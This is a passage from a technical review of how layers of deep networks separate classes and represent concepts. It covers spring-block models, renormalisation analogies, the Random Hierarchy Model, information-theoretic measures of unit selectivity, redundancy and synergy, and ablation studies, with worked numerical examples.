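He and Su conclude that a few units in one layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, since every layer contributes equally and only a little. This goes further than their evidence, because the fuzziness, like a point in the information plane, is an average over many inputs and can't show which layers mattered for a single image.

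### Springs, friction and noise

In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) set out to explain why many networks don't follow the law. They used a simpler measure, log(Tr S_w / Tr S_b), which compares the total variance within classes with the total variance between them.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose two classes have means of −1 and +1 on the first unit and the same mean on the second. The variance within classes is 0.5 on the first unit and 10 on the second. He and Su's fuzziness is 0.5 because it excludes the second unit, while the simpler ratio is 10.5. If the next layer scales the second unit's activations to a tenth, their variance falls to 0.1 and the ratio to 0.6, but the fuzziness stays at 0.5. This difference probably explains why He and Su regard nonlinearity as essential to the law, while Shi and colleagues cite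 proofs of the law for linear networks under particular conditions.

Shi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, varying the nonlinearity of the units and the amount of randomness in training. They set the nonlinearity by adjusting the slope of the activation function for negative inputs from 1 (a linear network) to 0 (ordinary ReLU). They varied the randomness through noisy data and labels, the learning rate, dropout or the batch size, and all four had similar effects. The late layers did most of the separating when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, while the early layers did most of it when nonlinearity was weak and noise was high. Between these extremes, all layers contributed about equally.

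One possible explanation comes from a folding ruler with one end fixed. If you pull the free end slowly, friction holds the inner joints and mostly the outer segments unfold. If you shake it as you pull, all the segments unfold about equally.

The model is a row of blocks joined by springs. Each spring represents a layer, and its extension represents how much that layer separates the classes. The first spring is attached to a wall, and the last is pulled to a fixed target, which represents the training labels. Friction represents the nonlinearity, and random jolts represent the noise of training. With strong damping, the position x_ℓ of block ℓ changes at the rate

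dx_ℓ/dt = σ( k(x_(ℓ+1) − 2x_ℓ + x_(ℓ−1)) + noise )

Here k is the spring stiffness, and the first term in the bracket is the difference between the pulls of the two neighbouring springs. The function σ returns zero if the total force is too weak to overcome friction, and otherwise subtracts the friction from the force.

Without friction, the springs share the extension equally. With friction but no noise, each block stops as soon as the difference in pull equals the friction μ_right that resists movement towards the target. Each spring therefore ends up longer than the one before it by μ_right/k. Under strong noise, blocks also get pushed backwards, so the friction μ_left in that direction matters too, and the difference becomes

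(μ_right − μ_left) / 2k

The table shows the result for four springs with a total extension of 8, a stiffness of 1, and friction of 1 towards the target and 2 away from it.

| Condition | Spring 1 | Spring 2 | Spring 3 | Spring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Friction, no noise | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Friction, strong noise | 2.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

At an intermediate level of noise, the springs are equally long again. The model therefore reproduces all three patterns seen in the networks, but only if friction is stronger away from the target than towards it. Shi and colleagues justify this by noting that noise accumulates from the first layer to the last, so the deepest layers get the noisiest gradients. This is an argument by analogy, because they don't calculate friction in either direction from a network's weights.

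An evenly stretched chain stores the least elastic energy, which led Shi and colleagues to check whether networks generalise best when their layers contribute equally to separating the classes. They found that such networks generally did. In one experiment, with a single run per learning rate, a rate of 0.0001 left the late layers doing most of the separating and gave a test accuracy of 91.9%. A rate of 0.001 spread the separation most evenly and gave 92.5%, while a rate of 0.01 shifted it to the early layers and gave 90.0%. The team also took a trained convolutional network whose late layers did most of the separating and continued training it with 5% dropout, which evened out the layers and improved accuracy. Raising dropout to 30% pushed the balance past even, and accuracy fell. The pattern also appeared on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and with other depths and widths. It is a correlation,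 however, since changing the learning rate or dropout can affect accuracy in other ways, and the energy of the springs has no established counterpart in a network.

In a 20-layer network, separation stopped improving at about the 14th layer and got slightly worse before the 18th. When Shi and colleagues removed the layers after the 13th and trained a new output layer, the shortened network reached a test accuracy of 89.6%. The spring model assumes that all the inner layers are alike, so in their convolutional experiment they pooled and upsampled after each activation function to keep every representation the same size. They expect networks with different kinds of layer to need a refined measure of separation and new mechanical models.

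## Layers as steps that discard fine detail

A classifier that gives similar vectors to different photographs of dogs has to discard some of the differences between those photographs. Physicists use a method called renormalisation to discard detail step by step, and some researchers have proposed that the layers of a deep network do something similar. This proposal is partly exact mathematics and partly analogy.

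### A block of spins replaced by one

The usual example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of spins that each take the value +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and the coupling J measures how strong this tendency is relative to the temperature. In the 1960s, Leo Kadanoff proposed dividing a grid of spins into 2×2 blocks and replacing each block with one spin, for example by majority vote. The new grid has a quarter as many spins at twice the spacing. One then works out how strongly the new spins are coupled and repeats the step.

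On a one-dimensional chain, there is an exact version that drops every second spin. Neighbours on the chain have a correlation of tanh J, and spins two places apart have a correlation of tanh² J. Once the spin between them is gone, these two are neighbours, so the new coupling J′ satisfies

tanh J′ = tanh² J

| Steps | Spacing | Correlation between neighbours | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
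| 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The surviving spins have exactly the same correlations with one another as before. Only the detail between them is lost.

Most systems need more than one parameter, and the parameters change at different rates. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick give an example with images. The probability of an image depends on its squared brightness, its squared gradient, its squared second derivative and so on, with weights y₀, y₁, y₂, …. Replacing each block of b×b pixels with one rescaled average multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). After three rounds with 2×2 blocks, y₀ is 64 times as large, y₁ is unchanged and y₂ is 1/64 as large. Physicists call parameters that shrink in this way "irrelevant" because they hardly affect large-scale observations.

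### The mapping to Boltzmann machines

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, connected this procedure to restricted Boltzmann machines. These have a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect to each other. Each joint state has a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), where E(v,h) is its energy, and training adjusts the weights so that the distribution of the visible units matches that of the data as closely as possible. In a stack of these machines, the hidden units of one serve as the visible units of the next.

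Kadanoff had also developed an approximate form of renormalisation that links the original spins v to fewer new spins h through an adjustable function T(v,h). If H(v) is the energy of the original system, summing over the original spins gives the energy H′(h) of the new one:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

The step is exact if the values of e^(T(v,h)), added up over all h, equal 1 for every v.

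Mehta and Schwab set T(v,h) = H(v) − E(v,h). H(v) then cancels, leaving Σ_v e^(−E(v,h)), which is proportional to the machine's probability for h. The hidden units therefore have the same distribution as the renormalised spins, and the step is exact if and only if the machine reproduces the data perfectly.

This result is exact, but it doesn't restrict which details the hidden units discard. Suppose each of the M hidden units is set by its own fair coin flip, independently of the visible units. Then T = −M ln 2 satisfies the condition for an exact step, although the hidden layer contains no information about the data. (This example needs connections between the visible units, but Mehta and Schwab state that their mapping holds for any Boltzmann machine.) De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, also constructed cases that satisfy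 the equations without performing renormalisation.

Whether trained machines coarse-grain is therefore an empirical question. Mehta and Schwab trained a stack with 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from a 40×40 Ising model just above its critical temperature, below which the spins align into a magnet. Each hidden unit came to depend on a local block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, although the network's design did not specify which spins were neighbours. Reconstructions from the top 25 units had the right large-scale features. However, a penalty on the weights pushed each unit to use only a few spins. Nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so many other compression methods would probably also have found local blocks.

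### Why relevance needs a target

Lin and colleagues object that renormalisation has little to do with finding patterns in unlabelled data. It keeps large-scale features because physicists have chosen to predict them. To predict whether a hot liquid will burn someone's finger, for example, one needs its temperature and almost nothing about its individual molecules. Someone interested in the molecules would have to keep the detail that renormalisation discards. Lin and colleagues therefore regard renormalisation as closer to supervised learning, in which labels determine what matters.

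For classifiers, this objection seems right. The texture of a dog's fur is fine detail that can identify the breed, while the lighting is a large-scale feature that usually doesn't matter. Mehta and Schwab had noted that in classification the task determines what is relevant, and limited their claim to unsupervised training. Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, accept that deciding what is relevant requires some prior preference, but point out that an unsupervised network still extracts features, which researchers can study.

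Lin and colleagues suggest that layers correspond to the steps that generated the data rather than to scales. Suppose a label determines an animal's shape and posture, these determine an image, and random processes then add a background, with each stage depending only on the one before. They prove that an observer can undo such a process one stage at a time without losing any more information about the label than the process already lost. The result is exact, but it doesn't show that training finds how to undo the process.

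### Numerical tests on magnets

Iso and colleagues trained a single Boltzmann machine on 25,000 configurations of a 10×10 Ising model, at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They then passed configurations repeatedly from the visible to the hidden units and back, and used a second network to estimate the temperature after each pass. Renormalisation moves a magnet away from its critical temperature, so a magnet slightly above that temperature looks hotter after every step. In the trained machine, the estimated temperature instead moved towards the critical value of 2.27. This is evidence against a literal equivalence with renormalisation, but only for repeated passes through one layer, not for passes up through a stack of layers.

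De Mello Koch and colleagues compared correlations at different distances, a more sensitive test than comparing average temperatures. The patterns from the machine and from renormalisation agreed very well at the largest scales but differed at small ones. Most of their comparison concerned a single layer.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), the more interesting question is how networks find functions that recognise dog-sized objects from pixel-sized input. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, using artificial data whose hierarchy they knew completely.

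In the Random Hierarchy Model, a class label produces a group of high-level features, much as "dog" might produce a head and a body. Each feature then produces a group of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. Each label or feature can produce any of several interchangeable groups, called synonyms. The rules are chosen at random once and stay fixed. No group can stand for two different features, so the input always determines the label.

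| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n_c | Number of classes | 8 |
| L | Number of levels | 3 |
| s | Features in each group | 2 |
| m | Synonyms for each feature or class | 8 |
| v | Different features available at each level | 8 |

An input in this example has s^L = 8 symbols. Generating it takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among eight synonyms, so each class has 8⁷ ≈ 2.1 million inputs and the eight classes together have 16.8 million.

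### Why about n_c·m^L examples are enough

A network that recognised synonyms could replace each pair of input symbols with the feature it stands for. This would halve the length of the input, and doing it three times would give the label.

Synonyms can be recognised by counting how often each pair occurs in each class. Within any class, two pairs that stand for the same feature occur equally often, because the class affects the pair only through that feature. Pairs that stand for different features usually have different frequencies, because the rules are random. The training set has to be large enough for these differences to stand out from chance variation.

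For one class and one position in the input, m^L sequences of choices lead to mv different pairs. Each pair therefore results from m^L/(mv) sequences on average, or 512/64 = 8 in the example. If the choices are independent, this number varies between pairs by about its square root, so the signal, which is the relative difference between the pairs' frequencies, is about 1/√8 ≈ 35%.

With P training examples, about P/(n_c·m·v) of them belong to a given class and have a given pair at that position. The relative sampling error is one over the square root of this number. Signal and error are equal when

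P/(n_c·m·v) = m^L/(m·v), so P = n_c·m^L

The vocabulary size v cancels out. In the example, P = 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or 0.02% of all possible inputs. With 512 examples, the sampling error would be about 100% and would hide the signal. Cagnetta and colleagues obtained the same formula without assuming independence, in the limit of many classes and many synonyms.

They also proved that a simplified network that sees only one group of input symbols learns to treat synonyms alike after a single training step with this number of examples. The evidence for complete deep networks is experimental. Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and recorded how many examples each needed to bring its error below a tenth of that from random guessing. The number needed closely followed n_c·m^L as they varied the numbers of classes (n_c), synonyms (m) and levels (L).

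Adding a fourth level to the example would double the input to 16 symbols. The formula would then give 32,768 training examples, eight times as many as before, while the number of possible inputs would rise to about 280 trillion. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of training examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Depth alone isn't enough to avoid this, because the same was true of deep networks trained in a way that leaves their representations almost unchanged.

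In the strongest test of the explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues removed the signal but kept the hierarchy, by choosing rules that made every group of features equally common in every class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

A clustering algorithm that uses the frequencies for all classes together could identify synonyms with fewer examples than the formula gives, about √n_c·m^L, or 1,448 in this case. It is an open question whether ordinary training can do as well.

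### Layers that ignore synonyms

Cagnetta and colleagues tested where in the network synonyms become equivalent by replacing all the groups at one level with synonyms and measuring how far each layer's vector moved. They defined a layer's sensitivity as the average squared distance its vector moved, divided by the average squared distance between its vectors for two unrelated inputs. A sensitivity of 1 means that exchanging synonyms changes the vector as much as choosing a new input, and 0 means that the vector doesn't change.

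With enough training examples, the network in the example developed this pattern:

| Layer | Levels at which it ignores synonyms |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 (output) | 1, 2 and 3 |

The first layer generally can't give synonyms the same value, because a weighted sum doesn't have enough adjustable weights to do this for all eight synonyms of every feature. Sensitivity to synonyms fell at all levels at about the same number of training examples, as did the test error, so the layers did not learn one after another.

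This is coarse-graining with a target, which Lin and colleagues said was necessary. The layers discard the choice of synonym because it doesn't affect the label, and keep the feature that the synonyms represent. As with neural collapse, low sensitivity to the choice of synonym doesn't prove that the information is gone.

The link to real data is much weaker. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, should need between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. Modern networks need a similar number, but the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses, and the resulting range is too wide for a strict test. They also cite more direct support from studies of image classifiers, in which a small, smooth deformation of a photograph that leaves its label unchanged eventually affects the representation less as depth increases.

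Language would be a harder test, because a word can have several meanings and some words are far more common than others. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest testing language models by swapping synonyms. They also suggest extending their own model to include features of unequal frequency and errors in the rules.

### Resolution and relevance

Matteo Marsili and colleagues measure how a layer groups its inputs without using labels or known synonyms. Song, Marsili and Jo (2017), in *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning*, count how many of M inputs produce each state of a layer, where a state is one pattern of zeros and ones across its units. If k_s inputs produce state s, that state has probability k_s/M, and the resolution H[s] is the entropy of the states, which Nothnagel and Geiger also estimated in binary networks. The relevance is the entropy of the frequencies themselves.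 If m_k states occur k times each, then

H[k] = −Σ_k (k·m_k/M) log₂(k·m_k/M)

The table shows four ways to group eight inputs.

| Inputs in each state | Resolution | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the third row, half the inputs are in a state that occurs four times, a quarter are in one that occurs twice, and a quarter are in states that occur once. The relevance is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. In the other rows, all the states are equally common, so their frequencies don't distinguish them.

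Song and colleagues conjecture that good representations have the highest relevance possible at their resolution. If so, m_k, the number of states that occur k times, must be proportional to k^(−β−1), where β is the number of bits of relevance gained for each bit of resolution given up. At β = 1, the sum of resolution and relevance is at its maximum and the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so a hundred times as many states occur once as occur 10 times.

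They tested this on a stack of Boltzmann machines trained on 60,000 MNIST digits, with ten hidden layers that narrowed from 500 units to 5. Resolution fell at every layer. Relevance rose until the eighth layer and then fell, and it stayed close to its theoretical maximum up to the sixth. The sixth layer, with 25 units, had the largest sum of resolution and relevance and a β of about 1.

Song and colleagues also generated new digits from each layer. The early layers produced some odd-looking digits, and the last layer produced stereotyped ones. The sixth layer best matched the training data in how often each digit appeared. They found the same link between β = 1 and good generation in other narrowing networks and with handwritten letters. But their score compares only how often each digit occurs, so a layer that produced just ten pictures, one of each digit, equally often would score perfectly.

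Relevance also can't show whether a grouping is meaningful. In the third row of the table, the relevance would be 1.5 bits no matter which four of the eight inputs were in the largest state. Even before training, the few layers that happened to have intermediate resolution had high relevance and power-law frequencies. Song and colleagues concluded that the main effect of training was to spread the layers over many levels of resolution. When they shuffled the pixels of the images, most layers of the trained network had either very high or very low resolution, so this spread depends on structure in the data.

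The principle doesn't hold for every kind of model. *Maximal Relevance and Optimal Learning Machines* (2019) reports that the relevance of Gaussian learning machines stays the same throughout training.

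## How information about a concept is divided among units

Like most of the measurements described so far, resolution and relevance treat the activity of a whole layer as a single state, so they don't show how information is divided among the units. A layer might hold the information about the concept "dog" in one unit, repeat it in fifty units, or hold it only in a combination of units that each carry none of it alone.

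### Selectivity and information in one unit

To measure how strongly a unit prefers one class, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 2 for dogs and 0.5 for everything else has a selectivity of (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.6. Selectivity is 0 if the unit's average is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates it.

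Ranking units by the mutual information I(C; h) between a concept C and a unit's value h can give a different order than ranking them by selectivity. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and each unit is either on or off. A unit that is on only for dogs has a selectivity of 1 and holds 0.47 bits about the class. A unit that is on for dogs and four other classes has a selectivity of only 0.38 but holds 1 bit about the class. If the concept is only whether the input is a dog, the first unit holds more information than the second, 0.47 bits compared with 0.11.

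The same trade-off appears in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues found that, with batch normalisation, the feature maps (filter outputs) of a convolutional network became less selective but had more mutual information with the class.

### Two copies and an exclusive-or

Two small cases show why neither number reveals whether a network needs a unit. Each has two binary units and a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the first case, both units copy the label. In the second, the units are independent fair coin flips and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ. (The scrambled version of the three-bit example stored its label this way.)

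| | Both units copy the label | Label is the exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of each unit | 1 | 0 |
| Label information in each unit alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Label information in both together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Label information lost by removing one unit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A unit can be perfectly selective for a concept and still be unnecessary because another unit holds the same information, and a unit with no selectivity can be essential.

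### Removing units from trained networks

Morcos and colleagues removed units from image classifiers by fixing their values at zero. In a small network trained on MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage.

In one study, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as more units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that generalised best were less affected by the removal of units than the five that generalised worst. The proposed explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so the network is more likely to depend on any given unit.

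Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. Removing a selective unit may lower accuracy for one class while raising it for others, according to a 2018 result reviewed in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared units with random directions, obtained by rotating the layer's space. Removing a unit affected particular classes more selectively than removing a random direction did, although the difference in overall accuracy was small. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports only a weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude, between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy that removing it causes in any one class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

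Redundancy probably explains part of this. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that when Amjad and colleagues removed several units together, the results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. It also notes that removing a unit after training tests a network that learned to work with that unit present.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the training objective to encourage or discourage selectivity in units. Discouraging it could improve performance, and encouraging it made performance worse. A network can therefore learn to perform well with less selective units, but this doesn't show that the selective units in an ordinary network do nothing.

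### How many units a concept needs

Another way to study how information is divided is to look for units that match a concept. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the part of an image that activates a filter with the part that people labelled as a concept, such as an airplane. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

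A filter counts as matching a concept at a score of 0.04. Two regions of 100 pixels each reach this score if they share eight pixels, since together they cover 192 pixels and 8/192 ≈ 0.04. Freiesleben (2023) criticises this low threshold in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* and notes that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.30. In a ResNet, as many as 37 filters matched "airplane", while only about a quarter of the concepts matched any filter.

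In *Net2Vec* (2018), Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi learned a weight for each filter in a layer so that the weighted sum of the filters' outputs would pick out a concept. Comparing this sum with the best single filter shows how much the other filters add. They found that most concepts required several filters and that a filter often helped to encode several concepts. A search for the best single filter would miss this code, which is distributed in both senses of the definition.

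Sparse probing is linear probing with a limit, k, on how many units the probe may use. If a probe with k = 1 does almost as well as one with many units, then one unit is enough to read the concept, though other units may also encode it. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features required combinations of a few units. In middle layers, some units seemed dedicated to a single property of the context, such as the language of the text. In larger models, probes needed fewer units per feature on average, but not for every feature.

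Like any linear probe, however, a sparse one gains nothing from the two units in the exclusive-or case.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, separates the kinds of sharing that the two small cases illustrate. For two units S₁ and S₂ and a label T, it divides the joint information into four parts:

I(T; S₁, S₂) = redundant + unique to S₁ + unique to S₂ + synergistic

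The information that two units, S₁ and S₂, carry about a concept can be divided into four parts. Redundant information is available from either unit, two unique parts are each available from only one unit, and synergistic information is available only from both together. The mutual information between S₁ and the concept is the redundant part plus the part unique to S₁, and likewise for S₂. The mutual information between the pair and the concept is the sum of all four parts. These three equations can't determine four unknowns. They give the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the size of either, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy.

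Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, use one by Makkeh and colleagues. Suppose the two units have the values s₁ and s₂. An observer learns only that at least one of the statements "S₁ = s₁" and "S₂ = s₂" is true. If t is the correct label, the redundancy is the average of

log₂ [ P(t | at least one statement is true) / P(t) ]

When both units copy the label, either statement raises the probability of the correct label from ½ to 1, so the redundancy is 1 bit. In the exclusive-or case, suppose both units are 0, so the label is 0. "At least one unit is 0" leaves three equally likely combinations, and the label is 0 in only one of them. The probability of the correct label falls from ½ to ⅓, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3) ≈ −0.58 bits. The other combinations give the same value. Each unit alone has zero information about the label,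 so its unique part must be +0.58 bits to cancel the negative redundancy.

Representational complexity summarises the decomposition as the average number of units an observer needs at once to obtain a piece of label information:

C = Σ (bits in a part × fewest units that reveal it) / total bits

| | Both units copy the label | Exclusive-or, redundancy set to 0 | Exclusive-or, Makkeh's redundancy |
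|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Unique to each unit | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Complexity C | 1 | 2 | 1.42 |

The middle column gives the intuitive answer, since one unit alone gives no information about the label. Under Ehrlich and colleagues' definition, C is (0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 2)/1 = 1.42. They report 1.89 for a similar case with eight activation levels per unit, where the shared statement is less misleading. Both definitions rank the exclusive-or as more complex than the copies, but the value of C depends on the definition.

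C is also an average, so it can be lower than the number of units needed to identify the label exactly. If four binary units together encode one of 16 labels, all four are needed to identify it, but C is 1.67. If each label has its own unit, C is 1.

### Complexity across layers and training

The decomposition has 7,579 parts for five units and more than 7.8 million for six, so Ehrlich and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier that narrows to five units in three successive layers. Each unit could take only eight values during training and analysis, which kept the mutual information finite.

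Over 20 training runs, C fell during training and was lower in later layers. The pattern was similar in the two five-unit layers of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where C stayed level or rose slightly for about ten epochs and then fell to nearly 1. By the end, almost all the label information was available from single units.

The fall in C is similar to the rise in linear readability with depth, although the two measures can disagree. A linear probe can add up evidence from many units, whereas C goes up when evidence is available only from a combination of units. The fall in C also doesn't mean that each class had its own unit, because C is also 1 when several units carry the same information.

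The output format doesn't seem to cause this result. When the MNIST network had to answer in a binary code, which has a complexity of 1.46, C in the hidden layers rose briefly and then fell below that value. With randomly assigned labels, C peaked at about epoch 200, as training accuracy rose. It then fell on the training images but stayed much higher on test images.

The decrease from layer to layer is less certain. Two other measures, an alternative decomposition by Reing and colleagues and an estimate of intrinsic dimension, also fell during at least part of training but did not decrease consistently across layers. The networks also had far narrower layers than those in practical use. For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues combine units into groups of d and prove that the true C lies between the grouped value and d times that value. If grouping units in pairs gives 1.2, C is between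 1.2 and 2.4. With groups of 100, the upper bound would be 100 times the lower bound, which is too wide a range to be useful.

### Relay information

A unit can hold information about the label that never reaches the output. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure the information that the label, the output and a set of hidden units have in common. Let X be the correct label, Z the network's output, Y_R the chosen units and Y₀ the other units in the layer. The relay information is

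I_R = I(X; Z | Y₀) − I(X; Z | Y_R, Y₀)

The first term is the information the output has about the label beyond what Y₀ accounts for. The second is what remains once the values of the chosen units are also known. It is zero if the hidden layer determines the output. In the two small cases, with a network that outputs the right label, the relay information of one unit is 0 bits for copies and 1 bit for the exclusive-or, the same values as in the last row of the first table.

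Hintze and Adami use a greedy search to find a minimal set of units. The search starts with all the units in Y_R and tries moving each one to Y₀. It permanently moves the unit whose removal leaves the most relay information, then repeats the process with the remaining units. For 20 units this takes 210 evaluations, while checking every subset would take about a million.

The method was tested on MNIST with two networks, each with 20 hidden units. One was assembled from ten small networks, each with two hidden units and trained to recognise a single digit, so it was known which units should relay which digit. The search found the right pairs. The other network learned all ten digits together, and its relays overlapped without clear modules. Fewer than 0.9% of all subsets relayed more information than the sets the search found.

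Setting units to zero confirmed that the relays matter. In an analysis that also accounted for the size of the set, relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the resulting damage for the assembled network and at least 45% for the ordinary one.

The search can fail when units are redundant. Hintze and Adami describe a layer in which three units relay the information and two others also hold all of it. Once only these five are left, removing any one of them loses no information, so the search has no basis for choosing and may end with either group. This description fits a version of the measure that does not condition on Y₀. With the formula above, moving one of two copies to Y₀ immediately reduces the other's relay information from 1 bit to 0. In either version, there may be more than one minimal set.

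Hintze and Adami suggest following every tied choice, but did not do so because they expected redundant sets to be uncommon. Such sets may be more common than they expected, since many relay units in their ordinary network could be removed individually with little loss.

The sample may also be too small. Hintze and Adami reduced each unit to two values, and by Nothnagel and Geiger's rule for binary layers, 60,000 images are far too few for 20 such units. Hintze and Adami argue that the errors are small because the label has only 3.32 bits of entropy.

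### Searching for selective units in a tabular model

Some recent studies still look for meaning in single units, but with statistical tests. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examined TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The model predicted outcomes for emergency patients, such as transfer to intensive care, and the study used the patients' diagnosis codes as concepts.

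Knauer and Rodner ranked all 2,304 units by their mutual information with each concept. If a fraction p of units have at least as much information about a concept as a given unit, that unit's surprisal for the concept is −ln p. Its selectivity for the concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. A unit in the top 1% for one concept and exactly in the middle for two others would have a selectivity of 4.6/(4.6 + 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 0.77.

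The highest selectivity found was 0.73, which was judged too low for a grandmother cell. The most salient and selective unit reached statistical significance on two of the four prediction tasks.

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) followed up with a newer version of the model. It used a simpler measure, each concept's share of the unit's total mutual information, and tested it for significance by shuffling the patients' labels. Fewer than 1% of units were significant. The most notable units corresponded to concepts such as heart failure and depressive episodes, whereas those in the first study corresponded to transport accidents and congenital malformations. The model, the measure and the selection of concepts had all changed, so it isn't clear which change explains the difference.

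In both studies, a unit's selectivity score depends on how many concepts the researchers include. In the second study, a unit equally informative about every concept scores 1/24 with the 24 broad diagnosis groups and 1/354 with the 354 narrow ones. Sparse probes missed the most selective units, as expected, because the units in a sparse probe are chosen for how well they predict one concept, whether or not they are also informative about other concepts.

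### Calibrated readings of a code model

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, addresses how the results depend on the choice of examples. To find the units that respond to a Python "for" loop in the language model OpenCoder-1.5B, he generated programs with such loops and compared them with programs in which "for" appears in another role, such as inside a comment or a name. A unit's reading is the difference between its average values in the two sets, divided by its normal spread on ordinary code. He then generated a second set of programs to see how much the readings change by chance.

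The "carriers" of a construct are the 5% of units with the largest readings for it, 7,373 of the model's 147,456. Carriers of the "for" loop were in all 24 layers and were most common among units that also carried many other constructs. Loops and comprehensions (a compact way to build lists) both use the word "for", but they shared only about a quarter of their carriers. By comparison, two random sets would share 5%, and two readings of the same construct shared 87%.

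Wilam also set the carriers to zero. Across 16 constructs, in places where grammar fixes the next token, this raised the model's loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing equally many random units, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 0.67. The carriers as a group therefore affect the output, but the test doesn't show how many of them are necessary, since the 5% limit was a choice. Which units count as carriers also depends on how normal behavior for a unit is defined. Coarser definitions kept a median of 73% to 87% of the carriers.

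### Whether to read concepts from single units

Freiesleben proposes that part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He argues that single units often fail both requirements. In the follow-up to network dissection, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This doesn't follow, because if the units are copies of each other, removing all of them destroys the information even though removing any one does nothing.

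Duede (2023) raises a more general objection in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. He accepts that activity patterns represent things in the functional sense that they help the network do its task, but he doubts that individual units correspond to particular aspects of the world. If every unit helps represent everything, retraining the network or changing one weight alters what every unit contributes. Each unit's meaning is then an accident of training, and we have no reason to expect it to match something people can name.

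This is a good reason not to assume that units have meanings, but some may still have them. A meaning that a unit acquires by accident during training can remain stable afterwards. The comparison with rotated directions also shows that units in some image classifiers are more specialised than arbitrary directions. The case for meaningful units is weaker for the coordinates of a residual stream, where a rotation leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

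Wilam points out that single units also have practical advantages, because researchers can read them directly without training a second model and can remove the units they have named. He takes no position on whether units are a better basis than learned features, which are the directions that methods such as sparse autoencoders extract from a layer.

In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Julien Colin and colleagues compared single units in an image network with features from sparse distributed codes. In three experiments with 560 people, the distributed features were easier to interpret, especially in the network's deepest layers. These features also contributed more to the network's decisions. The participants judged visual patterns, so the result may not carry over to language models.

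## How more concepts than units fit into one layer

Colin and colleagues compared single units with distributed features, which are directions in a layer's space. A layer has one dimension per unit but any number of directions, so a code built from directions might hold more concepts than there are units. This works only if concepts do lie along directions and the overlaps between those directions do little harm.

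### Concepts as directions

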